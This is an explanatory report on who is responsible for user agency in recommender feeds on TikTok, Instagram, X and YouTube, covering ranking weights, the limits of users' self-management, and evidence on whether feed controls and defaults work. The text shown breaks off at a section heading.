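# Who is responsible for user agency in recommender systems: designers, platforms, regulators and users

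## How recommender systems work and what user agency means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each one. Such systems pick the next video on TikTok and Instagram, the posts at the top of X (formerly Twitter), and much of what people come across on news sites, streaming services and online shops. They save people from searching catalogues too large to read through, but they also do most of the choosing, in ways that users cannot inspect and often struggle to control. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about whether users, designers, the firms that own these services or regulators should be responsible for this.

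TikTok might show a young woman a video, which she did not search for, in which somebody lists everything they ate that day. If she watches to the end, her feed may soon fill with diets, gym routines and before-and-after photographs. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, analysed interviews with 17 people in the UK, aged 18 to 25, who had lived with an eating disorder or disordered eating and who talked about TikTok's effect on them. One described watching a single video that happened to come up and then getting "more and more and more". She had tried telling the app she was not interested, and felt that it "seems to be working against you sometimes". Cases like this raise the question of who should notice what is happening to a user's feed and who can change it.

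In seventeen interviews, mostly with young women who had experienced anorexia, participants described how the drift feels. Larger datasets show that vulnerable people's feeds do differ from other people's. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The first group's feeds delivered 146% more appearance-oriented videos, 142% more exercise videos and 335% more dieting videos. Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) reported a similar finding from an internal study by Meta, which owns Instagram. Of 1,149 teenagers surveyed, 223 told Meta that Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies. Content close to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what those teenagers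 saw, against 3.3% for teenagers who reported no such feelings.

Neither comparison shows what caused what. Meta's researchers warned that their figures were correlations and that some of the teenagers may have gone looking for the material. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, judged the evidence insufficient to show whether prolonged use of TikTok makes eating disorders worse. We can consider user agency without resolving that question, because a person can have good reason to want a different feed and be unable to get one, whether or not her current feed is making her ill.

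### How a feed is built

Specialists know a good deal about how these systems operate, though few other people do, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The paper rejects the common assumption that the systems are black boxes too complicated to understand. Several firms also publish outlines of their own systems, and these agree on the main steps.

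The system first gathers candidates. X (2026), which has published code for its "For You" feed, draws on recent posts from accounts the user follows and on posts from the rest of the platform. To search the second, much larger pool, the system uses one model to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and another to do the same for every post, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove posts such as those the user has already seen and those from blocked accounts. On Instagram, a lightweight model cuts the pool of short videos to about 100 before more careful scoring begins, according to Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* (2025).

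For each remaining candidate, the system predicts what the user will do. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen different actions, including liking a post, replying, sharing, lingering over it and blocking its author. One of Meta's estimates is the chance that a viewer will leave within three seconds. These predictions are based on engagement signals, which are recorded behaviour such as watching, liking or sharing. A user can send a signal without intending to, for example by pausing over a video in dismay.

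The system then has to boil many predictions down to one number per item, and X's code does this with a weighted sum. It multiplies the probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results. A version with only three actions looks like this:

score = (weight for watching × P(watch)) + (weight for liking × P(like)) + (weight for sharing × P(share))

P(watch) is the predicted probability that the user watches to the end, and the other two terms are defined the same way. Suppose the system is choosing among three videos for the next slot in the young woman's feed. The videos and the numbers below are invented.

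| Video | P(watch) | P(like) | P(share) | Score with weights 10, 5, 5 | Score with weights 4, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What I eat in a day" | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 7.15 | 3.10 |
| Comedy sketch | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 6.00 | 4.80 |
| Pottery lesson | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 5.25 | 4.90 |

With the first set of weights, which favours watching, the diet video scores (10 × 0.70) + (5 × 0.02) + (5 × 0.01) = 7.15 and goes first. She will almost certainly not like or share it, but that has little effect on its score. With the second set, the order reverses, putting pottery first and diet last. The predictions about her are the same in both columns, so the change comes entirely from the weights, which the firm sets.

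Weights can also be negative. X gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting, so posts likely to prompt these actions rank lower. Suppose the firm in the example adds a fourth term, the probability that she will press "not interested", with a weight of −20. If that probability is 0.10 for the diet video and close to zero for the other two, the diet video's score falls by 2 points to 5.15, and it drops from first place to last. A system can therefore take account of what a user does not want. How much her objection counts depends on how well the system predicts it and how much weight the firm gives it.

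After scoring the candidates, the system sorts them from high to low and adjusts the list. TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar to one another, for instance because they use the same sound, and X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author.

The last step produces drift because the user's response becomes part of the history behind the next round of predictions. Suppose she watches the diet video to the end and the system raises P(watch) for similar videos from 0.70 to 0.80. With the first set of weights, the next such video scores 8.15, well above the comedy sketch. If she watches that one too, the gap widens, even though she never asked for any of these videos.

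In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts to measure how far this can go on TikTok. One account searched for fitness videos, watched the first 25 results, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching the fitness ones and skipping the rest. Of the 200, 76 were about fitness (38%). An account that skipped everything got 3 fitness videos (1.5%). The initial search was an explicit request, which the woman in the example never made. But in a separate check without the search, an account that watched only the cooking videos in its feed still ended up with far more of them than accounts with no history. Real people have several interests and watch less consistently than a script, so their feeds may shift less sharply.

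Firms have reason to rely on viewing data because every video produces some, whereas many viewers rarely press a button. They also have a financial motive. The Knight First Amendment Institute has argued that firms tune their feeds for measures such as session length and return visits because these represent attention that can be sold to advertisers. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a commentary on a leaked TikTok formula of the same general form, interprets the formula's weights as the value the company places on a like, a comment or a stretch of viewing time. On that reading, a score estimates what showing the video is worth to the company.

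### What user agency is

In this report, user agency means a person's ability to understand, evaluate and meaningfully influence what a system shows them. The wording follows *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Kaplan and colleagues define agency more narrowly as the ability to influence content. The broader definition is more useful for questions of responsibility, because a person who cannot tell why a feed has changed is less able to change it back.

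Wu and colleagues divide agency into two parts. Perceptual agency is the ability to see and understand what the system does, including which data it uses and why a particular video appeared. Behavioural agency is the ability to change what it does by withholding permission to use data, stating preferences, or giving feedback that has an effect.

Information asymmetry limits perceptual agency, because users can see the recommendations but not how the system arrived at them. Power asymmetry, the imbalance between the user's control and the system's, limits behavioural agency. Publishing code only partly reduces information asymmetry. X's overview of its system shows whether each weight is positive or negative, but not how large it is. Twitter was the first major platform to publish a full engagement formula, but even then, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*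 pointed out that only the company could answer some of the most interesting questions, using its own experiments on users.

A user can have one part without the other. The woman in Parnell and colleagues' interviews understood fairly well that watching one video led to more, but she had no effective way to stop it. Another user might skip diet videos out of boredom and change her feed without knowing that skipping affects it, so she could not do it again on purpose.

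Agency is narrower than autonomy, which means governing oneself by one's own values. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) distinguishes two senses of autonomy. Descriptive autonomy is a set of capacities, such as acting from motives one recognises as one's own, responding to reasons, and stepping back to change one's mind. Normative autonomy is the right to be treated as someone who has those capacities. A website designed to mislead its visitors violates this right even if experienced visitors recognise the deception and their capacities are unharmed.

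User agency concerns a person's relation to one system, and a person can have it without having autonomy. Someone might understand her feed perfectly, control every setting, and use that control to serve a compulsion she wishes she did not have. Conversely, a man who has thought about it and is happy to let an app choose his evening's viewing is autonomous, though he controls almost none of its choices. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that nobody chooses in isolation from outside influence, and that a recommender can help people act on their own goals by removing irrelevant options. Low agency therefore does not prove that a system has damaged anyone's autonomy, but it leaves a person with little means of correcting a feed that conflicts with her values.

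Satisfaction is also different from user agency. Jonathan Stray, a researcher interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, argued that ranking by engagement is not universally bad for users, because people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. That seems right, but it is a point about satisfaction. A person can enjoy a feed she has no way to change, and she may not realize this until she tries to change it.

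User agency depends on what the controls do and where they are placed, not just on how many there are. In *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025), TikTok announced controls for how often its feed recommends each of more than ten popular topics, and stated that they would not eliminate any topic entirely. That may be enough for someone who wants less travel content, but someone recovering from an eating disorder may want no videos of a certain kind, and a control that only makes them less frequent doesn't meet her need, however many other controls she has. TikTok's "Not Interested" option appears only when a user presses and holds on a video or opens the "Share" menu, and users may not think to look there for a way to see less of something.

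### Who decides what

Four parties make decisions that shape a feed.

Users decide what to watch, what to skip, which controls to try and whether to keep the app, and the system responds to these decisions. But users make them one video at a time, and none of them looks like a decision about what the feed will show next week.

Designers, the people who plan and build the product, decide which behaviour the system records, what explanation appears beside a video, where the controls go, and which settings apply by default, when the user does nothing. The firm, the company that owns and profits from the service, decides which outcomes the ranking weights reward, how much engagement to give up for other goals, and what its staff have the time and permission to fix. Designers mostly work for firms, so in practice their roles overlap. The distinction still matters because a designer who can move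 a button may have no say over what the feed maximises.

Regulators decide what firms may do, what they must disclose and what happens if they refuse. They can also set conditions on how platforms rank videos, as the European Commission has tried to do by acting on TikTok's feed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 regulation of online platforms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* recommends that both product designers and policymakers use design transparency, user choices and defaults, and assessments of long-term impact.

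In the case of the body-image feed, the user could notice first that something felt wrong, but she could see only her own feed. The firm could see the pattern across many users. Meta's researchers measured it on Instagram. TikTok has said that it takes steps to interrupt frequent recommendations of some material, such as extreme fitness content, that is fine occasionally but may be a problem in bulk. The designers could have put "Not Interested" where she would find it, and the firm could have given it more weight in choosing what to recommend. A regulator could have required either change, or required the firm to look for the pattern.

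Because knowledge and power are spread in this way, the thesis of shared responsibility holds that users should not have to understand and steer recommender systems alone, and that each of the other parties owes them help suited to what it can do. Designers owe users explanations they can follow and controls that work. Firms owe them a system whose aims allow those controls to have an effect. Regulators owe them rules that bind firms even when this conflicts with the firms' interests. Users share the responsibility too, because only they can say what they want from a feed. Wu and colleagues, drawing on interviews with 19 users, conclude that meaningful agency requires "shared responsibility beyond user action".

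## The argument that users cannot carry the burden alone

Shared responsibility would be unnecessary if a careful user could, by her own efforts, get a feed that she understands and can influence. The argument that she cannot has four premises:

1. To steer a feed, a person must know how her actions change it.
2. Much of that knowledge is out of users' sight, and acquiring the rest takes more time than anyone has.
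3. The system gains information about the user faster than she gains information about it, and firms test designs on users.
4. Some effects of recommender systems are collective, so no individual's settings can alter them.

The conclusion is that individual diligence may help a good deal but cannot secure user agency on its own.

### What a user has to know

People can drive well without understanding engines, which looks like a counterexample to premise 1. They also use phones, lifts and dishwashers without knowing how these work. If users had to understand ranking models to count as capable, they would fail to meet a standard that nobody applies to other technology.

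The objection is right that a user doesn't need to know how a model turns her viewing history into a list of numbers. Premise 1 only requires her to know which actions bring more of something, which bring less, and roughly how strongly. A driver has this kind of practical knowledge when she knows which pedal slows the car. She learned it easily because the car responds at once and in the same way each time, and because every other car has the pedal in the same place. A feed is harder to learn because it responds with a delay, the firm can change the weights overnight, and each app puts its controls somewhere different. Unlike a driver who brakes to slow down, a viewer also often sends signals without meaning to.

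Drivers also manage without mechanical knowledge partly because other people help keep their cars safe. Manufacturers have to meet safety standards, and in many countries an inspector checks the brakes. The comparison therefore fits the thesis of shared responsibility fairly well.

Users do pick up some practical knowledge on their own. They notice that a feed changes after they linger on something, and they form what researchers often call folk theories about what the system responds to. Many then try to train their feeds by skipping quickly past what they dislike and liking what they want. They have good reason to try, since Kaplan and colleagues ran automated TikTok accounts that changed their feeds substantially by watching some videos and skipping others.

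But a working theory can be right about the direction of an effect and badly wrong about its size. In the previous section's example of three invented videos, watching has a weight of 10, and liking and sharing have weights of 5 each. One user believes that likes drive her feed, so she stops liking diet videos. P(like) falls from 0.02 to 0 and the diet video's score falls from 7.15 to 7.05, still well ahead of the comedy sketch at 6.00. Another user believes that watching matters most and starts skipping diet videos. If P(watch) falls from 0.70 to 0.40, the score drops to 4.15 and the video goes from first place to last. The first user's feed stays the same despite her effort, and she has no obvious way to find out why.

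People who know that an algorithm is at work can still misjudge its influence on them. *Recommender Systems and Autonomy*, by Djeffal, Hitrova and Magrani, cites research in which users who were aware of algorithms remained confident of their own autonomy and did not allow for the algorithms' possible influence on them. Working theories are consistent with premise 1, since a person who trains her feed is using the knowledge that premise describes. But they count against premise 2, because they show that users can get some of that knowledge with little effort, by trial and error.

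### Hidden knowledge and the cost of finding it

Premise 2 comes from an older debate about privacy. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, law professor Solove (2012) called the usual legal approach "privacy self-management". This approach gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use. Under it, their consent makes almost any collection or use legitimate. Solove accepted that some self-management is necessary but argued that the law relies on it for work "beyond its capabilities".

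Some of Solove's reasons concern how people make decisions, but his structural reasons would hold however well people decided. Too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each separately. Harm often comes from many pieces of data that different organisations combine over time, so a person deciding whether to reveal one piece cannot know what it will later contribute to. In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, Solove later compared relying on such rights to arming a person with a dagger to fight an entire army.

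The best-known estimate in this debate comes from McDonald and Cranor (2008), who calculated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. The median policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. From audience figures, they estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading all those policies would take about 244 hours a year, with a range of 181 to 304, or 40 minutes a day when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. Using timings from volunteers, they estimated that skimming each policy for a single fact would still take 154 hours a year. Cranor, who studies privacy policies professionally, told Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, that even she did not spend 244 hours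 a year on them.

The same method, time per task multiplied by the number of tasks, gives a rough figure for recommender systems. Suppose a user reviews her settings on each platform a few times a year, because her interests change and so do the menus. Between reviews, she corrects the feed by marking unwanted items. Then:

hours per year = platforms × [(reviews per year × minutes per review ÷ 60) + (365 × corrections per day × seconds per correction ÷ 3,600)]

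The inputs below are assumptions, not measurements.

| | Light | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Reviews per platform per year | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Minutes per review | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Corrections per platform per day | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Seconds per correction | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Hours on reviews | 1.0 | 6.7 | 32.0 |
| Hours on corrections | 2.4 | 15.2 | 48.7 |
| **Total hours per year** | **3.4** | **21.9** | **80.7** |

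The middle case comes to about 22 hours. For comparison, McDonald and Cranor note that the average US taxpayer spent 26.4 hours on federal income tax in 2000. Few people would spend that long on paperwork for a video app, but it is less than a tenth of 244 hours, and many people could find the time. Most people use a handful of recommender systems, not 1,462, so Solove's objection that there are too many organisations is much weaker here. Premise 2 is therefore overstated as a claim about time.

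The argument is stronger as a claim about knowledge hidden from users. The 22 hours cover opening menus and pressing buttons, but not finding out whether any of it worked. Wu and colleagues point out that the "why you see this" explanations on Facebook and TikTok give only broad categories, without showing how strongly each signal counted or how a user's adjustment changed the result. Many controls are simple on/off switches. Solove's point about combination also applies, since a user deciding whether to finish one video would have to know how it will combine with months of earlier viewing.

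If the problem is that users lack knowledge, teaching them seems an obvious remedy. In the example above, the first user's efforts would have worked if that user had known that watching counts for more than liking. Schools could teach this in a minute, and everyone would still be free to watch what they like.

Experience with similar teaching in other fields is discouraging. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), Chater and Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists reviewing their own field, quote the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argued that the costs of financial-literacy education almost certainly far outweigh its benefits, and that it shames people for their losses while deflecting calls to regulate the market. They also describe a promising technique for training people to spot misinformation, prompting them to think about accuracy, but its effect barely replicated and faded quickly.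 In *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), a reply to critics, they still doubt that targeted lessons change the behaviour they target, but they value general education because informed citizens are more likely to vote for good policies.

This evidence comes from finance and fake news rather than feeds, so it is a reason to keep expectations modest but not to dismiss lessons about feeds. A short lesson on how watching and liking affect a feed could well do some good. It would make what is already public easier to learn, which would weaken premise 2. But teachers cannot explain ranking weights that firms do not publish, and a lesson goes out of date when a firm changes its ranking.

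### Who learns faster

Firms can use A/B tests to find out what works. In an A/B test, a firm shows one version of a feature to a random group of users and another version to a second group, then compares what the two groups do. Users lack this method because only the firm can run such a test on its own ranking.

Suppose 20% of the videos in a woman's feed are about dieting, and regularly pressing "not interested" would cut that to 18%. She wants to know whether pressing it is worth the trouble. She would have to count about 6,000 videos before she starts pressing the button and another 6,000 afterwards to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this change from ordinary variation at the usual 5% significance level. At 100 videos a day, that takes four months, during which her interests, the season and the ranking formula may all change. A firm that tries the same button on 100,000 users and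 withholds it from another 100,000 collects ten million observations from each group in a day. Videos in one person's feed are not independent, so both she and the firm would need more data than this calculation suggests, but the firm would still have more than enough.

The gap is much smaller when the effect is large. A user doesn't need 12,000 videos to notice a shift as big as the one Kaplan and colleagues produced by having accounts watch or skip fitness videos. Premise 3 therefore holds only for fine adjustments, since a user can discover coarse ones in an evening.

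Unequal learning can benefit the person who knows less. A patient is better off with a doctor who knows far more about his illness than he does, and a feed that quickly finds what a person enjoys is doing what many people opened the app for. The inequality becomes a problem when the party that knows more has different interests and can act on them.

Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that the way digital markets work leaves every consumer in a state of "defencelessness and susceptibility" to power imbalances. They call this digital vulnerability and describe it as architectural, relational and data-driven. Their theory differs from the common view that vulnerable consumers belong to particular groups, such as children, whose weaknesses set them apart from the average adult.

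Digital vulnerability is architectural because firms build the setting in which people choose, down to the size of a button and which option is pre-selected. It is relational because it grows as the relationship between the user and the service develops. Micklitz, who helped develop this theory, explains in *Digital and Financial Vulnerability in Payment Services* (2023) that the longer someone uses an app, the more she trusts it and the more the firm knows about her. The firm can use that position to identify weaknesses, or even to evoke them. Vulnerability is also data-driven because records of behaviour let firms fit their methods to the person. Brenncke similarly argues in *Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law* that shops exploited behavioural weaknesses long before the internet, but that the data economy has made such practices more common, more personal and more effective.

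On this account, vulnerability depends more on circumstances than on the type of person. A confident adult might scroll past diet videos for years and then, after an illness or a break-up, start watching them to the end. Her viewing record would show the change, perhaps before she had thought about it. Intelligence and education offer limited protection against this, so the theory supports premise 3 even for users who are good at managing their feeds.

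If vulnerability is universal, however, regulators need another way to decide whom to help first. This is also a practical question for the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024) warns that consumers in vulnerable circumstances are more likely to suffer harm from subscription traps and pressure selling. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) concludes that vulnerability increasingly affects most if not all consumers, and sets out measures both for specific groups and for everyone. Combining the two seems most sensible, because a firm may be able to exploit anybody while the damage can still fall mainly on people who are ill, in debt or very young.

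### Effects beyond one person's settings

Premise 4 concerns the limits that would remain even if every control worked perfectly. A recommender system selects from a pool of items that people have made, often with the ranking in mind. If diet videos attract a million viewers, creators have reason to produce more of them. When one woman removes them from her feed, the creators lose one viewer, and even if 2% of viewers do the same, the incentive is almost unchanged. She can change what she sees, but she has practically no effect on what creators make. She also cannot change what the system shows her friends, her children's classmates or her fellow voters, all of whom affect her life.

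Some writers argue that this has large political consequences. EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights groups that is campaigning for legislation, claims that manipulative design weakens trust in digital environments and limits democratic participation. Djeffal and colleagues argue that recommender systems can affect collective self-determination as well as individual choice. These effects are much harder to measure than a change in one person's feed. Premise 4 requires only that some effects operate through other people's feeds. The incentives of creators are enough to meet that requirement, so the premise does not depend on the gravest political claims.

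Premise 4, however, supports a slightly different conclusion from the other three. User agency concerns only what a system shows the user herself, so her inability to change the feed's effect on an election does not reduce her agency. The pool of available content is an exception, because a person who wants careful reporting or gentle exercise videos can only receive them if someone has a reason to make them. Apart from this exception, premise 4 shows that agency is not enough, because a society in which everyone steered their own feed expertly could still have problems that no one's steering would solve.

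Defenders of user choice can answer that this is true of every market. Shoppers collectively influence the price of bread, even though no single shopper sets it. They can add that premises 1, 2 and 3 do not apply to leaving a feed, since anyone who dislikes it can delete the app without knowing anything about weights or signals. If enough people left, the firm would lose advertising revenue and have a strong reason to improve.

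The hardest objection to answer is that users can leave, which shows that they are not powerless. But leaving ends a person's relationship with the system, and agency means having influence within that relationship. The threat to leave can give her that influence if the firm can tell why people are going and if a rival offers a different kind of feed. A departing user stops producing viewing data and rarely explains why she left. If her friends and favourite creators stay behind, she also loses contact with them, though they had nothing to do with the ranking she objected to. Many people put up with a feed they dislike because of the people on it, and they look like satisfied customers in the firm's figures.

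The conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form than the premises suggest. A diligent user can push a feed in a broad direction or quit, but she cannot reliably check whether her finer adjustments work or find out how much her objections count. The claim that someone else must help her depends on a further principle, that responsibility requires capacity.

### Changing individuals or changing systems

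Chater and Loewenstein offer an explanation for why so much effort goes into asking users for more diligence despite these limits. They distinguish two ways of framing a social problem. In the i-frame, the problem lies in individuals, and the remedy is to help them act better through information, reminders or gentle prompts known as nudges. In the s-frame, the problem lies in the system of rules and institutions, and the remedy is to change that system, for instance by regulation or taxation. They compare society to a game, where the i-frame is about how well people play and the s-frame is about the rules.

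They had spent much of their careers on the i-frame and came to think this was a mistake, partly because the results were small. They cite an analysis of 126 randomised trials by two US nudge units, covering 23 million people. The average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in trials published in academic journals.

Chater and Loewenstein's more serious charge is that firms promote the i-frame to avoid the s-frame. BP popularised the personal "carbon footprint" with an online calculator, which presented climate change as a matter of each person's habits. Drinks and packaging companies funded Keep America Beautiful, a campaign with the slogan "People start pollution. People can stop it", while the industry lobbied against limits on packaging. Chater and Loewenstein see the same pattern in privacy, where technology companies favour consent buttons and oppose tighter rules. IAI's *Privacy and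 the Dark Side of Control* similarly argues that companies use the appeal of personal control to shift the risks of data collection back onto the people whose data they collect. Chater and Loewenstein expanded their charge into a book, *It's on You* (2026).

Measures aimed at individuals may also weaken public support for broader policies. In experiments that Chater and Loewenstein describe, telling people about a green-energy nudge reduced their support for a carbon tax. When the researchers also explained how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose. In a field study in Japan, households asked to report their energy-saving actions were less supportive of such a tax.

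The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, rejected nearly all of this in *The real world of policymaking*. Sunstein had worked on more than 2,000 US regulations and knew of no case in which an individual-level measure had stopped a systemic one. He argued that surveys about carbon taxes are no evidence of how legislatures behave. He added that governments mostly use behavioural science to reform systems. For example, officials justify fuel-economy standards on the grounds that buyers neglect future savings. Sunstein thought good reforms fail because of trade-offs and honest disagreement, and that blaming scheming by powerful groups amounts to a "conspiracy theory".

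Chater and Loewenstein answered that their account does not require a conspiracy, because each firm can separately pursue its own interests through lobbying and publicity, as standard economics would predict. Their argument seems stronger, but Sunstein is right that the experiments measure opinions, not legislation. His experience is limited evidence too, because a proposal that loses support early may never reach an official. The experiments also do not concern recommender systems. A platform that announces new feed controls may be trying to avoid regulation, or its users may have asked for them, and the announcement alone does not show which.

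Richard Thaler, Sunstein's co-author, made a more practical objection, which Chater and Loewenstein recount in *The rhetoric of reaction extended*. He argued that American politics is so broken that systemic reform has no realistic chance, and that nudges are among the few tools left. His objection is weaker in the EU, where the Digital Services Act already binds large platforms.

For feeds, the two frames also overlap. A button that turns off personalised ranking is a tool for individuals, but a law requiring every large platform to provide one changes the rules. If the law also made the unpersonalised feed the default, many people would get it without touching a setting. Chater and Loewenstein concede that the boundary is unclear in such cases, citing defaults that people hardly notice. Their criticism applies most strongly to controls that a firm offers as a substitute for rules, and not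 to controls that rules require and regulators check.

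## What happens when platforms give users controls

Large platforms already offer many controls, including feedback buttons, topic settings and time limits. They also offer feeds ordered without a profile of the user, because EU law requires it. A control is useful to people only if they find it, use it, get a different result and prefer that result. Most studies look at only one or two of these steps.

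### Finding the control

Some controls are easier to find than others. On LinkedIn, a menu above the feed lets users put the most recent posts first. Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, gave LinkedIn five out of five for usability. TikTok users have to open the settings and then "Content preferences" to switch off personalised feeds.

Meta made the non-profiling feeds on Facebook and Instagram hard to use, which led to a Dutch court case described in *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026). Users had trouble finding the option, and the apps went back to the profiled feed at the start of every session and even when the user moved from one section to another. Somebody who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to choose the non-profiling feed about 300 times a month. The court ordered Meta to preserve the choice, and Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026.

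On YouTube, the control is the setting for YouTube History, the record of what a user has watched. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) reports that, when the website and apps were checked that February, switching this setting off was the only way to get a feed without profiling, and the set-up screens never mentioned that such a feed existed. Switching it off also removes a feature the user may want, since she can no longer look up a video she saw last week. EDRi had a motive to look for faults because it was making a legal complaint, but anyone can check the steps it lists.

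Official audits have not settled whether people can find these settings. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), EY auditors recorded the option as "directly and easily accessible" on Facebook and Instagram. The Dutch court reached the opposite conclusion about the same apps. *Beyond the Checkbox* criticizes the audits for overlooking how users experience the controls.

### How many people use it

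Few people use ranking controls other than following and unfollowing accounts. Most of the platforms that contributed to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reported that at most a few percent of users do. Hardly any usage figures are public for non-profiling feeds. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for experts to help find out how often users switch to them.

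X is an exception, with far more than a few percent of users on a feed other than the default. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) surveyed active American users in July 2023 and found 76% on the default ranked feed and 24% on the chronological feed. Part of the reason may be that X showed the chronological feed in its own visible tab, called "Following". Habit may also have contributed, because Twitter's longtime users had started out with a chronological feed.

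Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder, which suggests that teenagers pause after a set time on the app, illustrates what a default does because Meta has tried it both off and on by default. From 2021 teenagers had to switch it on themselves. An internal document showed that at one point only 1.8% of them used it, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), which covered a trial in which four US states accused Meta of misleading the public. In late 2024 Meta switched the reminder on by default for teenagers. The following year Meta said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions on, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*.

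The jump from 2% to 97% probably exaggerates the effect of the default. The second figure covers a whole set of restrictions, and under-16s need a parent's consent to turn them off, so some of the 97% may have wanted to but couldn't. But Meta's own staff expected the default to matter. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, reports testimony from George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, that his team had argued for switching the reminder on automatically for younger teens and that the company refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics record how long and how often people use Meta's products, so managers must have thought the default would change what teenagers did. Defaults affect behaviour partly because changing a setting takes effort and partly because many people never learn that the setting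 exists.

Percentages like these are easy to misread. In 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. His figure was accurate, but it covered only teenagers who had set a reminder. If 18 teenagers in 1,000 set one, about 16 in 1,000 keep it on. A small share can also make the number of people seem lower than it is. Volichenko testified that roughly two in every 1,000 teenage users took up Instagram's features against excessive use, and Meta's lawyer replied that this still came to hundreds of thousands of teenagers, as The Next Web reported.

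### Whether the control works

A control that is on by default may still have little effect. A TikTok tool set a time prompt at 60 minutes a day by default. In the company's tests, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to internal documents in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024).

That is a drop of 1.4%. An average can hide larger effects on a few people. If one teenager in 40 cut an hour a day and the rest carried on as before, the drop would be the same. But TikTok does not seem to have aimed for a large reduction. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that Kentucky officials alleged in a lawsuit that the company judged the tool partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. The officials also alleged that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than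 10%, which would have meant an average below about 98 minutes.

Feedback buttons are supposed to change the feed. The best-known test of them is *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The researchers collected data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned volunteers to groups. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four feedback signals or, in a control group, no signal. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

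The most effective signal, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, Engadget reported. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" about 11%. Mozilla also surveyed 2,758 people, 39.3% of whom felt the controls had no effect, according to DataEthics.eu. That view is too pessimistic about "Don't recommend channel" but close to right about "Not interested". The prevention rates are imperfect, however, because they count any similar video as unwanted, and a person who rejects one cooking video may have disliked only that cook.

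Kaplan and colleagues found that TikTok's button of the same name had a much stronger effect. They copied the history of an automated account that had watched cooking videos to several accounts, then had those accounts behave differently for 200 videos each. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested" on each cooking video. The last figure was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history of watching cooking. In fifteen further runs, on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in ten and no better in five. The accounts in these runs watched each video before rejecting it, so an explicit objection can outweigh the signal from watching.

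The effect did not always last. In a final stage, some accounts stopped objecting and started watching the topic again. In five of the fifteen runs, accounts that had used the button then got significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept using it. For accounts that had only skipped, this happened in eleven runs. A platform cannot tell from viewing data alone whether a person has changed her mind about cooking and wants to see more of it, or is recovering from an eating disorder and does not want more of the diet videos she watched in a bad week.

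These results do not show that controls have improved since 2022. Mozilla studied real people on YouTube, many with long viewing histories, whereas Kaplan and colleagues used new TikTok accounts to object to every video on a topic. Only a repeat of Mozilla's test would show whether YouTube's buttons work better now. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that findings about TikTok also go out of date quickly and are hard to reproduce. It cites a review that found no audits of Instagram.

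*Instagram Teen Accounts Recommend Body Shaming, Hateful, and Sexual Content* (2025), by the campaign group Accountable Tech, describes a two-week test in which five young people used teen accounts with the default protections on. Instagram recommended sexual content to all five accounts, and content about body image and disordered eating to four. The test shows that the protections let such content through, but not how much they blocked, because it had so few testers and no ordinary accounts for comparison.

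### Turning the ranking off

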